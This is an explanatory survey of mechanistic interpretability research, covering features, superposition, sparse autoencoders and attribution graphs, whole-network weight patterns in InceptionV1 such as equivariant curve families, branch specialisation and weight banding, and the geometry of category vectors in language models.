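# Hierarchical features and whole-network weight structure in neural network interpretability

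## From single activations to the structure of a whole network

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers and chatbots. Engineers train a network instead of programming its behaviour by hand. Training starts with random numbers, often billions of them, and adjusts them until the network's outputs fit the training data. When it ends, nobody knows what any given number is for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work backwards from the numbers to the procedure they implement, much as a reverse engineer works out a program's logic from its compiled code.

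Most interpretability research explains something small, such as one unit in an image classifier or how a language model got from one prompt to one answer. A smaller body of work examines whether the things a network represents fall into families and hierarchies, and whether its weights follow patterns that hold for any input. Describing this larger structure requires terms for the small parts.

### Neurons, features and circuits

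A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, its activations, for every input. Training fixes the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. In a simple layer, the network computes the activation of a neuron (a single hidden unit) by multiplying each activation in the layer below by a weight and adding the products. If the layer uses the common ReLU function, it then replaces a negative total with zero.

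InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, contains a neuron that detects cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced how it works in *Zoom In* (2020). Earlier layers detect wheels and windows, and the car neuron activates when windows appear in the upper part of the image patch it covers and wheels in the lower part. The wheel, window and car activations all rise for a photo of a parked car and stay near zero for one of an empty beach, but the weights are the same for both. Because the weights encode the arrangement of windows above wheels, a researcher who knows what the neurons detect can read it from the weights without running the network on any images.

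Wheel, window and car are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Together with the weights that connect them, they form a circuit. Olah and colleagues gave evidence beyond suggestive pictures that people can understand such circuits. They used their understanding of the algorithm behind InceptionV1's curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges, to set every weight by hand. The handmade version largely reproduced the behaviour of the original.

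A feature does not have to correspond to a single neuron. The activations of a layer with 500 neurons form a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a feature can be any direction in that space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons. On this view, when several features are present at once, their contributions add. For example, the activations might be the strength of "car" times the car direction plus the strength of "tree" times the tree direction.

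Language models are mostly transformers, which handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which contains the neurons. Every layer reads from and adds to one shared vector per token, called the residual stream. Each MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Since the stream runs the whole length of the model, a feature in an early layer can act directly on one many layers later. The connections are therefore much denser than in a network where each layer connects only to the next.

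### Superposition and learned features

Olah and colleagues found that in the layer of InceptionV1 after the car neuron, the car feature was spread over several neurons that seemed to be mainly dog detectors, rather than concentrated in a better car neuron as one would expect. Another neuron in the network responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such neurons polysemantic. These neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another neuron with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them matter.

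Their explanation was superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are *almost* at right angles. The overlap between these directions causes interference. If the car and dog directions overlap a little, a photograph containing only a car will also slightly activate the dog direction. When cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can filter out this false signal, and the benefit of storing more features outweighs the interference.

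Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Rarity makes this packing worthwhile, and a language model has many rare things to represent. The researchers thought it very unclear how much carries over from toy models to real networks.

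If superposition is common, neurons are the wrong units of analysis, and researchers have to find the feature directions some other way. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training penalises errors in the rewritten activations and the use of many features at once. For the layer where cars and dogs share neurons, a perfect SAE would have one dictionary entry for cars and another for dogs.

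A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input through a few features at a time, so its features can stand in for the block's computation. This lets researchers work out connections from feature to feature and ignore the neurons in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from a single layer's residual stream but helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The paper's largest transcoder, for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

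Researchers now dispute whether the field needed to stop using neurons as its units of analysis. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the network he had helped to make the standard example. Shone and Dunlap (2026) re-examined three old objections to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and found them weaker than researchers had assumed. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream. The problem of scale remains whichever units researchers use.

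### Why millions of features need an order of their own

No one can understand a network by going through its possible activations one by one, because its inputs vary in too many ways. A hundred properties that can each be present or absent already allow about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and images and texts vary in far more than a hundred ways. Chris Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares this problem with understanding software. It argues that a program's memory also has an astronomical number of possible states, but programmers can still understand the program because the memory divides into variables and the code is a finite description of what happens to them. Activations correspond to the memory and weights to the code. Interpreting a weight requires knowing which features it connects, just as interpreting a line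 such as `y = x + 5` requires knowing what *x* and *y* stand for.

Features therefore replace too many combinations to examine with a list. But the list for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million entries, with hundreds of trillions of possible pairings between them. A person reading one entry per second nonstop would need most of a year to finish, and would learn what each feature represents but very little about how the model works.

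Features made the space of activations manageable because that space had structure. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) proposed applying the same approach to the set of features, which may have structure too. Olah compared such a set to a large database, which people can understand despite its size because its entries follow a scheme.

The simplest such scheme is the feature family, a group of features that do the same job for different values of some variable. InceptionV1's curve detectors form a family because each responds to curves at a different angle. Together they cover the full circle, so one description plus an angle replaces the whole set. The pattern of weights connecting early curve detectors to later ones also rotates with the angle. Olah also pointed to neurons in language models that respond to a given token in a given language, which would form a family with two variables.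 He guessed that there are also families for prominent people and for emotions, and called nearly everything in the essay extremely speculative.

Olah described the larger ambition with an analogy from an earlier article by Voss and colleagues, in which interpretability is the anatomy of neural networks and work on circuits has been the study of tiny veins. Anatomists also study larger structures, such as the heart and the respiratory system, which nobody would find by cataloguing veins without asking what they belong to. The analogy raises the question of whether neural networks contain comparable structures.

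Early work on image models had already found enough candidates for larger structure that Olah and colleagues sorted them into two categories, motifs and structural phenomena. A motif is a small pattern that recurs within a network. For example, InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads facing left and a mirrored pathway for dog heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to either. *Zoom In* calls this "unioning over cases", and a researcher who has understood it once can recognise it elsewhere. A structural phenomenon is a large-scale property of the network, such as similar neurons gathering in the same branch (branch specialisation) or weights forming stripes (weight banding). Knowing a motif helps researchers read individual circuits faster, but they cannot work out how the whole network is laid out from instances of that motif alone.

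### What an explanation of one prompt leaves out

Scale would matter less if people only wanted to know why a model gave a particular answer, but for safety they also want to know how it will behave in general. Olah gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a statement one would like to be able to make. That statement covers every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in training. Machine learning mostly deals in averages over a known distribution, and even a million honest answers don't guarantee that the next one will be honest.

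Elhage and colleagues sketched a route to such claims. If researchers could list all of a model's features, they could use the full list to check whether the model has any circuit for deliberate deception, and they might also notice dangers nobody had thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues stressed that understanding a model on a narrow range of inputs would not be enough. In their toy networks, features that tend to occur together often sit at right angles, so a narrow sample of inputs can hide interference from features outside it. Even a complete list of features would not show what they do in combination. Olah revisited the idea in 2023, called it vague and was unsure how anyone would formalise "deliberate".

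It does show why an explanation has to be global, which is to say it has to hold for all inputs because it comes from the weights. A local explanation covers a single input. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues are the most developed local method. Each graph shows the features active on one prompt and the effects between them, and the strength of the link from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

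*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*),

where *a* is the activation of the source on that prompt and *w* the weight between the two. When the source is inactive, *a* is zero and the link vanishes, however large the weight. Take a photograph of a car whose windows are hidden behind a hedge. A graph for that photograph would show wheels contributing to "car" and nothing at all about windows.

A graph of active features can leave out inactive features that help explain a model's behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer", and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model confidently invents a fact, one has to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppression by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin, a method that works well when a researcher already suspects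 what to compare.

Nor do local explanations simply add up. The same team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none; each candidate covered only some of the prompts. Twelve graphs would then show twelve somewhat different sets of parts, and a reader could not tell from the graphs whether the model has one mechanism for the word or several. (Some other gaps come from the method and would trouble a global account too. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War the graph traced the answer "B" to the option's label and skipped how the model picked out 1945.)

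Studying weights avoids these blind spots because weights exist whether or not a feature is active. In the arithmetic circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues could see that features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features, though no single sum would reveal both connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from the same research programme, is motivated by the hope of extending this to a context-independent description of the whole computation.

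However, Ameisen and colleagues found the global connections mostly hard to understand. One cause is interference weights, which are connections between features that don't help the model and exist because many features share too few dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say that avoiding these weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs, so the field's focus on single prompts was partly a way to avoid a harder problem.

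### Starting from small parts

Researchers who care about lying could look for it inside the model directly instead of starting with features such as wheels and curves. Olah calls this the top-down approach and argues that it makes it too easy to find what one expects.

Suppose a researcher tests whether a layer of an image model detects dog heads by using a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict "dog head" from the layer's activations. Even if the probe succeeds, the layer may contain only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. The probe can combine these to predict a dog head, but the network itself may not combine them until the next layer. Similarly, in the car circuit, a probe could predict "car" from a layer that detects only wheels and windows. The probe's accuracy alone does not show whether a layer detects the whole object or only its parts. The weights can help, because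 they show what the later neurons take as input.

Olah wanted researchers to be able to check doubtful higher-level claims against small circuits, without everyone having to work at the level of single weights forever. Similarly, mathematicians rarely write proofs from the axioms and programmers rarely write machine code, but both can return to that level when necessary. The 2022 note gives a related reason for putting features before modules, the larger blocks into which a network might divide. Olah thought a program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but a program whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be far harder.

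The dog-head example makes a better case for checking claims against the weights than for starting the search there. A researcher can guess at a large structure first and then check the guess against the weights. As *Zoom In* acknowledged, the bottom-up approach gains rigour by making small claims about circuits, which cover much less than claims about what a model does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, long the main home of the bottom-up programme, has shifted substantially away from full decomposition over the past year. It now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months, along with descriptions of model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons concern urgency, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models now, and leave open whether full decomposition would have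 worked.

### Hierarchy among features, pattern among weights

"Larger organisation" can mean two things, and they call for different evidence.

Features can form a hierarchy based on how general they are. A taxi is a kind of car and a car is a kind of vehicle, and a model may represent all three. (The relation between a wheel and a car is part to whole, and shows up as a circuit instead.) Researchers usually look for hierarchy in the directions of features and in which features are active together. Standard SAEs and transcoders are poorly suited to showing it because they produce a flat list, in which "vehicle" and "taxi" would be separate entries with no marked relation. As the dictionary grows, broad features tend to split into narrow ones. A narrow feature can also replace a broad one on some inputs, which can leave, for example, a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.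 Ameisen and colleagues grouped related features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information, and concluded that the field probably needs hierarchical dictionaries.

The other kind of structure is the pattern among the weights, meaning which parts of the network connect strongly to each other and whether the connections form blocks, bands or repeated shapes. A researcher can look for this pattern without running the model on any input.

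Families of related features might be visible in a network's weights. If features connect more strongly to related features than to unrelated ones, a map of the connections should place related features near each other, and we could find the families without having to name them first. Olah hoped for this, and the curve detectors, whose weights rotate along with the angles they detect, are an encouraging case.

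A hierarchy in the activations may not match the structure of the weights. Features for taxis and ambulances might be closely related in meaning yet feed different parts of a network, one that processes city streets and another that processes hospitals. Strong weights also connect competing features, such as those for the left-facing and right-facing dog heads. So a hierarchy in the activations is at most a prediction about the weights, and it still has to be checked.

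Superposition, where it occurs, would make the check harder. Features that share neurons interfere least if they rarely appear at the same time, so they would tend to be unrelated, like cars and dogs. Olah attributed the scarcity of large-scale structure found in language models by 2023 to superposition, and took most of the examples in *Interpretability Dreams* from image networks.

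## Large-scale patterns in the weights of image networks

The first concrete evidence of larger structure came from InceptionV1. Researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published this evidence in 2020 and 2021 in the Circuits series in the online journal *Distill*. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, and one curve detector covers the whole picture. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) extracts a graph of concepts from the weights of vision transformers, which are a newer design than InceptionV1. InceptionV1's early layers are small enough for people to look at every neuron.

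### Families of features

The first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 neurons. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) sorts them into families such as line detectors, curve detectors and fur detectors, but describes the families as ad hoc and many of them as "categories of convenience". The best candidates for real families are those in which every member is the same feature under some transformation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) collects examples of these.

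A single layer contains ten rotated copies of a curve detector. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. Some colour neurons respond to one hue in the centre of a patch and the opposite hue around it, and the network has versions for different hues. Orientation and hue can also interact. A colour contrast detector might respond to blue on the left and yellow on the right. Rotating it by 180 degrees gives a detector for yellow on the left and blue on the right, and so does moving both colours halfway round the colour wheel. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common, such as snout detectors for dogs facing left and right.

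The researchers call this property equivariance. If *x* is an image, *g* a rotation and *f*(*x*) the list of activations in a family, then

*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*).

The *g* on the left-hand side rotates the image, while the *g* on the right-hand side shifts the activations along the list, so each curve detector has the activation its neighbour had before.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) rotated images that strongly activated one curve detector and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each detector's activation rose and fell smoothly around its preferred angle, and as one detector's activation fell, the next one's rose. The ten detectors leave gaps in the full circle of angles, however, including two large ones. Neurons that respond to curves at two different angles help fill these gaps.

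### How the weights between two families repeat

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, and the earlier ones feed the later ones. Olah and colleagues picked four detectors from each of two layers, spaced 90 degrees apart and chosen for their clean weights. Each later detector receives positive weights from the early detector at the same orientation and negative weights from the early detector at the opposite orientation. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow that pattern.

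| Early detector | Later, 0° | Later, 90° | Later, 180° | Later, 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +4 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 90° | −1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 180° | −2 | −1 | +4 | −1 |
| 270° | −1 | −2 | −1 | +4 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right. The weight depends only on the angle between the two detectors, so the sixteen entries take only three values: +4 for the same angle, −1 for a quarter turn in either direction and −2 for a half turn. In symbols, *W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*)), where *T* rotates both detectors by the same amount. For two families of ten detectors, the same rule would reduce a hundred weights to at most ten distinct values.

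If a curve activates only the early 0° detector, with strength 1, the later totals are the first row of the table, and ReLU turns them into 4, 0, 0, 0. If the picture is rotated by 90 degrees, the second row applies and the output becomes 0, 4, 0, 0, so the output shifts with the picture. A curve at an in-between angle might give the first two early detectors activations of 1 and 0.5. The later totals are then 3.5, 1, −2.5 and −2, so the ratio between the first two detectors rises from 2 to 3.5.

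In the real network each entry is a small grid of weights, because the position of the early curve relative to the later one matters. The grid rotates with the curve's orientation, since an early detector excites the later detector of the same orientation along the line of the curve. Hue families follow the same rule with different weights. Neurons for the same hue excite each other, those for slightly different hues inhibit each other, and the weights between very different hues are close to zero.

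To check their interpretation, Olah and colleagues trained a second network in which they forced half the neurons to exist in 16 rotated copies. They expected it to learn the features that naturally form rotated families, and it did learn curve, boundary and oriented fur detectors. Its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it. The experiment supports the researchers' account of which features come in rotated versions, but it cannot show how exact the copies in an ordinary network are. The researchers noted that one member of a family may have slightly different connections or a small exception, and that finding the families took a lot of close study of neurons.

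There is now a theoretical reason to expect this kind of symmetry in weights. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved that if a network as a whole is equivariant, some choice of parameters gives the same function with every layer equivariant. The proof assumes that the parameters are identifiable, which roughly means that the function determines them up to harmless changes such as renumbering the neurons. InceptionV1 is only approximately equivariant, and probably more so for mirror images than for rotations, since few photographs show dogs upside down.

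### Factoring weights to make them visible

A convolutional neuron with a 5×5 grid that reads from a layer of 256 neurons has 6,400 weights, which is too many to look at one by one. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, recommend compressing them with a one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It approximates the weights as a sum of a few products,

*W*[*x*, *y*, *c*] ≈ *S*<sub>1</sub>[*x*, *y*] × *C*<sub>1</sub>[*c*] + *S*<sub>2</sub>[*x*, *y*] × *C*<sub>2</sub>[*c*] + …,

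where *x* and *y* give the position in the grid and *c* the input neuron. Each *C* is a group of input neurons with positive shares. Each *S* is a map of where that group excites the neuron and where it inhibits it. With three groups, the maps can serve as the red, green and blue of one tiny picture.

The method worked especially well on an unexpected family, the high-low frequency detectors. These are fifteen neurons in the layer mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side of a boundary and coarse or smooth texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) factored the weights of six of them together and found that two groups of input neurons largely explained all six. One group responds to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, almost regardless of orientation. Each detector has one group on one side of the boundary and the other group on the opposite side, at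 an angle that differs from detector to detector. InceptionV1 has a narrow layer at this point, which does something similar to the factorisation and may make the result look unusually clear. But the same two groups also appear in AlexNet and other networks, some of which have no such layer.

To connect neurons that are more than one layer apart, *Visualizing Weights* multiplies the weight matrices between them and ignores the ReLUs. The results, called expanded weights, can be misleading. Suppose a fine-texture neuron on the left of a boundary has a weight of +2 to detector A, which responds to fine texture on the left, and −2 to detector B, which responds to fine texture on the right. A boundary detector in the next layer has a weight of +1 from each. The expanded weight is 2 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 0, which suggests that the texture neuron has no influence. When the network runs, however, the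 ReLU sets B to zero, so the boundary detector receives 2 from A. *Visualizing Weights* reports this kind of cancellation in a real boundary detector.

Factoring can put detectors with opposite roles in the same group. Factoring every neuron separately also produces a different set of groups for each one, which makes it hard to assemble a picture of the whole network. The usual alternative is to study only the largest weights, but this leaves out a long tail of small ones, and the researchers did not know how much the small weights contribute to the computation.

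### Branches that specialise

Most of InceptionV1 consists of blocks with four parallel branches, which cannot exchange information until the block joins their outputs. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that similar features tend to gather in the same branch. The earliest example they knew of was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose designers split its first two layers in half to train it on two graphics processors. After training, one half of the first layer held black-and-white edge filters and the other low-frequency colour detectors.

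In InceptionV1, some families of related neurons are concentrated in the smallest branch, which uses 5×5 grids. In mixed3a, this branch has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons but contains all nine of the detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour. In the next layer, mixed3b, it has 96 of 480 neurons and all 30 of the curve-related ones. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the chance of the first result would be less than one in 10<sup>8</sup>, and of the second less than one in 10<sup>20</sup>. These odds are probably too extreme because the researchers defined the families after looking at the neurons, but selective labelling seems unlikely to account for a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>.

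A more serious worry is that the branch differs from its neighbours in grid size as well as in being separate, so curves may just need a larger grid. But Voss and colleagues point out that mixed3a and mixed3b contain fairly similar features at the same scale, yet the 5×5 branch has no curves in mixed3a and no colour detectors in mixed3b. Their explanation is a feedback loop in training. If the first half of a branch happens to contain something useful for detecting curves, curve detectors in the second half become more useful, and training then favours better parts for them in the first half.

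The split between colour and black-and-white reappears when researchers retrain AlexNet, train other architectures with two early branches, or replace ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled photographs, with Places, a collection of scenes. The evidence that curve branches recur is only anecdotal.

The same split recurring across models suggested that the branches might be exposing a division that exists without them. Voss and colleagues tested this on the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches:

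1. They took the matrix *W* of weights from the first layer to the second, with one row for each neuron in the first layer and one column for each neuron in the second.
2. They replaced every weight with its absolute value. A strong inhibitory connection then counts as much as a strong excitatory one, because the aim is to see which neurons interact at all.
3. They applied a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, |*W*| = *σ*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + *σ*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …, in order of strength *σ*. Each *u* gives one number to every neuron in the first layer, and each *v* gives one to every neuron in the second.
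4. They used a neuron's numbers in the first two patterns as its coordinates on a map. Neurons that lie close together tend to connect to similar neurons.

In a small example, two colour detectors each connect with strength 3 to the same two neurons in the next layer, and two edge detectors each connect with strength 2 to two other neurons. All other weights are zero. The first pattern has strength 6 and is nonzero only for the colour detectors and their targets. The second has strength 4 and is nonzero only for the edge detectors and their targets. The method finds both groups without any information about what the neurons detect.

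In InceptionV1 the first coordinate separated colour from black-and-white, as the branches had in AlexNet, and the second seemed to follow frequency. A version of the network trained on Places gave a similar map. The second coordinate suggested that a network with more than two branches would divide by frequency as well as colour. The researchers trained a small model with four branches in its first layer and got a high-frequency black-and-white branch, a mid-frequency branch that was mostly black-and-white, a mid-frequency colour branch and a low-frequency colour branch.

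Olah later called this map more satisfying than the branches themselves, because it places neurons along several axes and does not depend on a split that an engineer built in. But it covers only the two layers nearest the pixels, where the features are simplest, and people still had to look at the neurons to name the axes. (Researchers who divide whole networks by clustering their connections as a graph look for such groups on a larger scale.)

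Specialisation is much harder to see in later layers. Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters in AlexNet's later layers but could not be confident that these were more than noise. Olah attributed this to superposition, which would spread a feature across neurons in several branches. Cammarata disputes that superposition occurs in InceptionV1 and has since retrained that network.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, returned to the question using learned features instead of neurons. He trained sparse autoencoders on five middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, and measured how much of each feature's direction lay in a given branch. The 5×5 branch again had themes: complex shapes in mixed4a, animals facing or standing to one side in mixed4b, and particular kinds of dog in mixed4d and mixed4e. A 1×1 branch favoured colour. But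 the features were far less concentrated in single branches than in the early layers. Animal-part features in mixed4d typically had a share of 0.4 to 0.6 in the 5×5 branch. Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full count, and gives no figure for what chance would produce. The study makes it plausible that specialisation continues into the middle layers in a weaker form.

### Stripes in the last layer

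Ludwig Schubert, one of the Circuits researchers, found the third pattern by accident and thought it was a bug. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) factored each neuron's weights into three groups and coloured the maps. Most layers showed a variety of shapes, but the last convolutional layer of several common networks showed horizontal stripes in neuron after neuron. A stripe means the weights change from top to bottom of the grid but hardly at all from left to right.

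The affected networks all end with global average pooling, which replaces each neuron's grid of activations, for instance 7×7 positions, with their average and so discards where in the image anything was. AlexNet, which lacks this step, has no stripes. Petrov and colleagues therefore proposed that banding is a learned way to preserve spatial information before pooling. Vertical position is informative in photographs, where sky is usually above ground.

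They tested this on a simplified network of six groups of convolutions followed by global average pooling. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, which rules out a numerical bug and shows that their direction comes from the photographs. When they removed the pooling step, so that the final classifier received all 49 positions separately, the stripes disappeared. However, the classifier then had 49 times as many parameters and overfitted. They repeated both changes in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. Rotating the images turned the stripes in all three networks. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19, and the article doesn't explain why.

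In another variant, the researchers averaged only along each row, so the classifier lost horizontal position but kept vertical position. The last layer then didn't have to encode height, and its stripes did seem to disappear. But clear stripes appeared in the layer before it, which surprised the researchers. Pooling evidently affects banding, but the need to preserve information that the final pooling step would discard cannot fully explain why banding forms.

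In independent work, *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that networks can still encode location after global average pooling, with the location indicated by which channels (the outputs of individual neurons) are active. This information depended on the order of the channels, whereas object recognition mostly did not. The experiments did not look for stripes, so they show that the proposed function is possible but not that the stripes serve it.

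Petrov and colleagues could not say whether banding helps or harms a network, and they drew no design advice from it. A more recent study of a different layer-wide pattern did lead to a practical change. In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025) averaged all the weight grids in a layer into one. Individual neurons favour particular directions, but in many trained image classifiers the average was nearly unchanged by rotation or reflection. Untrained networks and a network trained to count heads lacked this symmetry.

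In ResNet-18 the symmetry dropped sharply at a few layers because of the blank padding around the image. Those layers move across the image two positions at a time, and with the standard image size they meet the padding only at the top and left edges. The lopsided weights were an adaptation to the border and carried no information about the objects in the picture. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained a related network, which labels every pixel in an image, with padding that avoids the problem. The share of pixels that kept their label when the image was mirrored rose from 91.4% to 93.6%, and the network's overall accuracy barely changed.

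## How language models represent categories and their members

The feature families in InceptionV1 consist of near-copies, such as one curve detector at ten angles. Concepts in language also differ in how general they are, and most of what a model represents about animals should carry over to dogs. In 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago proposed an exact geometric form for the relation between a category and its members. Others have since disputed how much of this geometry comes from the model rather than the way of measuring it.

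### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

Researchers use the word "hierarchical" for taxonomy, position in a tree, and composition. Evidence about one of these is only weak evidence about the others.

In a taxonomy, categories contain members, as "animal" contains "dog". A model learns these relations in training, and they hold whatever the prompt.

A tree can also exist only in the prompt. Someone might describe a family tree or nested folders and ask for the route from one item to another. An item numbered 7 may be at the top of one tree and the bottom of the next, so the model has to compute each item's position from the prompt.

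Composition builds complex features from simple ones, as the car neuron in InceptionV1 builds "car" from wheels and windows. Language models need composition to distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor", which contain the same words. Simply adding up one fixed vector per word would represent both sentences identically. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested an older proposal that multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its grammatical position before adding the results. If "actor" is (1, 2), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1), then multiplying every coordinate of the word by every coordinate of the position gives (1, 0, 2, 0) for the actor as subject and (0, 1, 0, 2) for the actor as object. A formula of this kind captured over 60% of the variance in how three large language models represented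 such sentences. The sentences all followed one template and had no nested clauses, so the result covers composition only one level deep.

### A category at right angles to its subdivisions

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) set out the Chicago proposal, which concerns taxonomy, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They analysed the last step of a language model, which computes the probability of each possible next token. By then the model has condensed the text so far into one vector, *ℓ*. A weight matrix called the unembedding holds a vector *g*(*y*) for every token *y*. The model scores each token by the dot product *ℓ* · *g*(*y*), which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. Because the token vectors are weights, they don't change with the input, so any pattern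 among them holds for every input.

Park and colleagues first "whiten" the token vectors by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. A matching change to *ℓ* keeps the model's probabilities the same.

Their definitions start from sets of words. If *Y*(*w*) is the set of tokens with attribute *w*, then *z* is subordinate to *w* when *Y*(*z*) is a subset of *Y*(*w*), as mammal words are of animal words. A vector represents "animal" if adding it to *ℓ* makes animal words more likely without affecting anything else that can vary freely, such as whether the text is in French or English. It must also leave the relative odds of different animal words unchanged, because a vector that favoured "dog" over "robin" would partly represent "mammal".

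Under these requirements every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. With a suitable choice of origin and length, the rule for any attribute is

*v*<sub>*w*</sub> · *g*(*y*) = |*v*<sub>*w*</sub>|<sup>2</sup> if *y* has attribute *w*, and 0 if it does not.

Park and colleagues then proved that a parent vector is at right angles to the offset that leads from it to any of its children:

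*v*<sub>animal</sub> · (*v*<sub>mammal</sub> − *v*<sub>animal</sub>) = 0.

For example, suppose a tiny vocabulary has "dog" at (3, 0, 0), "robin" at (0, 3, 0), "trout" at (0, 0, 3) and all its plant words at (0, 0, 0).

- **Mammal** is (3, 0, 0). Its dot product with "dog" is 9, its own squared length, and with every other word it is 0. By the same reasoning bird is (0, 3, 0) and fish is (0, 0, 3).
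- **Animal** is (1, 1, 1). Its dot product with each of the three animal words is 3, again its squared length, and with the plants it is 0.
- **The offset** from animal to mammal is (3, 0, 0) − (1, 1, 1) = (2, −1, −1). Its dot product with the animal vector is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the two are at right angles.

Adding the animal vector to *ℓ* raises the scores of "dog", "robin" and "trout" by 3 each. This multiplies the odds of each word relative to a plant word by *e*<sup>3</sup>, or about 20, and leaves the odds among the three unchanged. The mammal, bird and fish vectors are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the animal vector meets the triangle at a right angle at its centre.

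In general, a language model represents sibling categories as the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If the model can set the probability of each sibling freely, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three siblings and a tetrahedron for four. Dividing mammals into dogs and cats adds another shape, in directions at right angles to those already in use.

### The WordNet test

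To test this on a real model, Park and colleagues took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google model whose token vectors have 2,048 dimensions. That left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They used 70% of the words in each category to estimate its vector and kept the other 30% for testing. To estimate the vector, they looked for a direction along which the words had nearly equal projections.

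The theory predicts a value of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. Held-out members had values near 1, and random words had values near 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the values for held-out members also fell to about 0. The vectors therefore reflect something that the words in a category share.

Next they checked whether moving along a parent contrast changes the relative scores of the child categories. Adding the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal" shifted the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, and the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by −0.06. Individual shifts in the reptile-mammal comparison had a spread of about 1.2 in either direction, so the odds between particular reptiles and mammals did change. The test also doesn't show how the added vector would affect the text the model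 writes. The shift depends only on that vector and the two token vectors, so it is the same for every prompt and can be computed without running the model.

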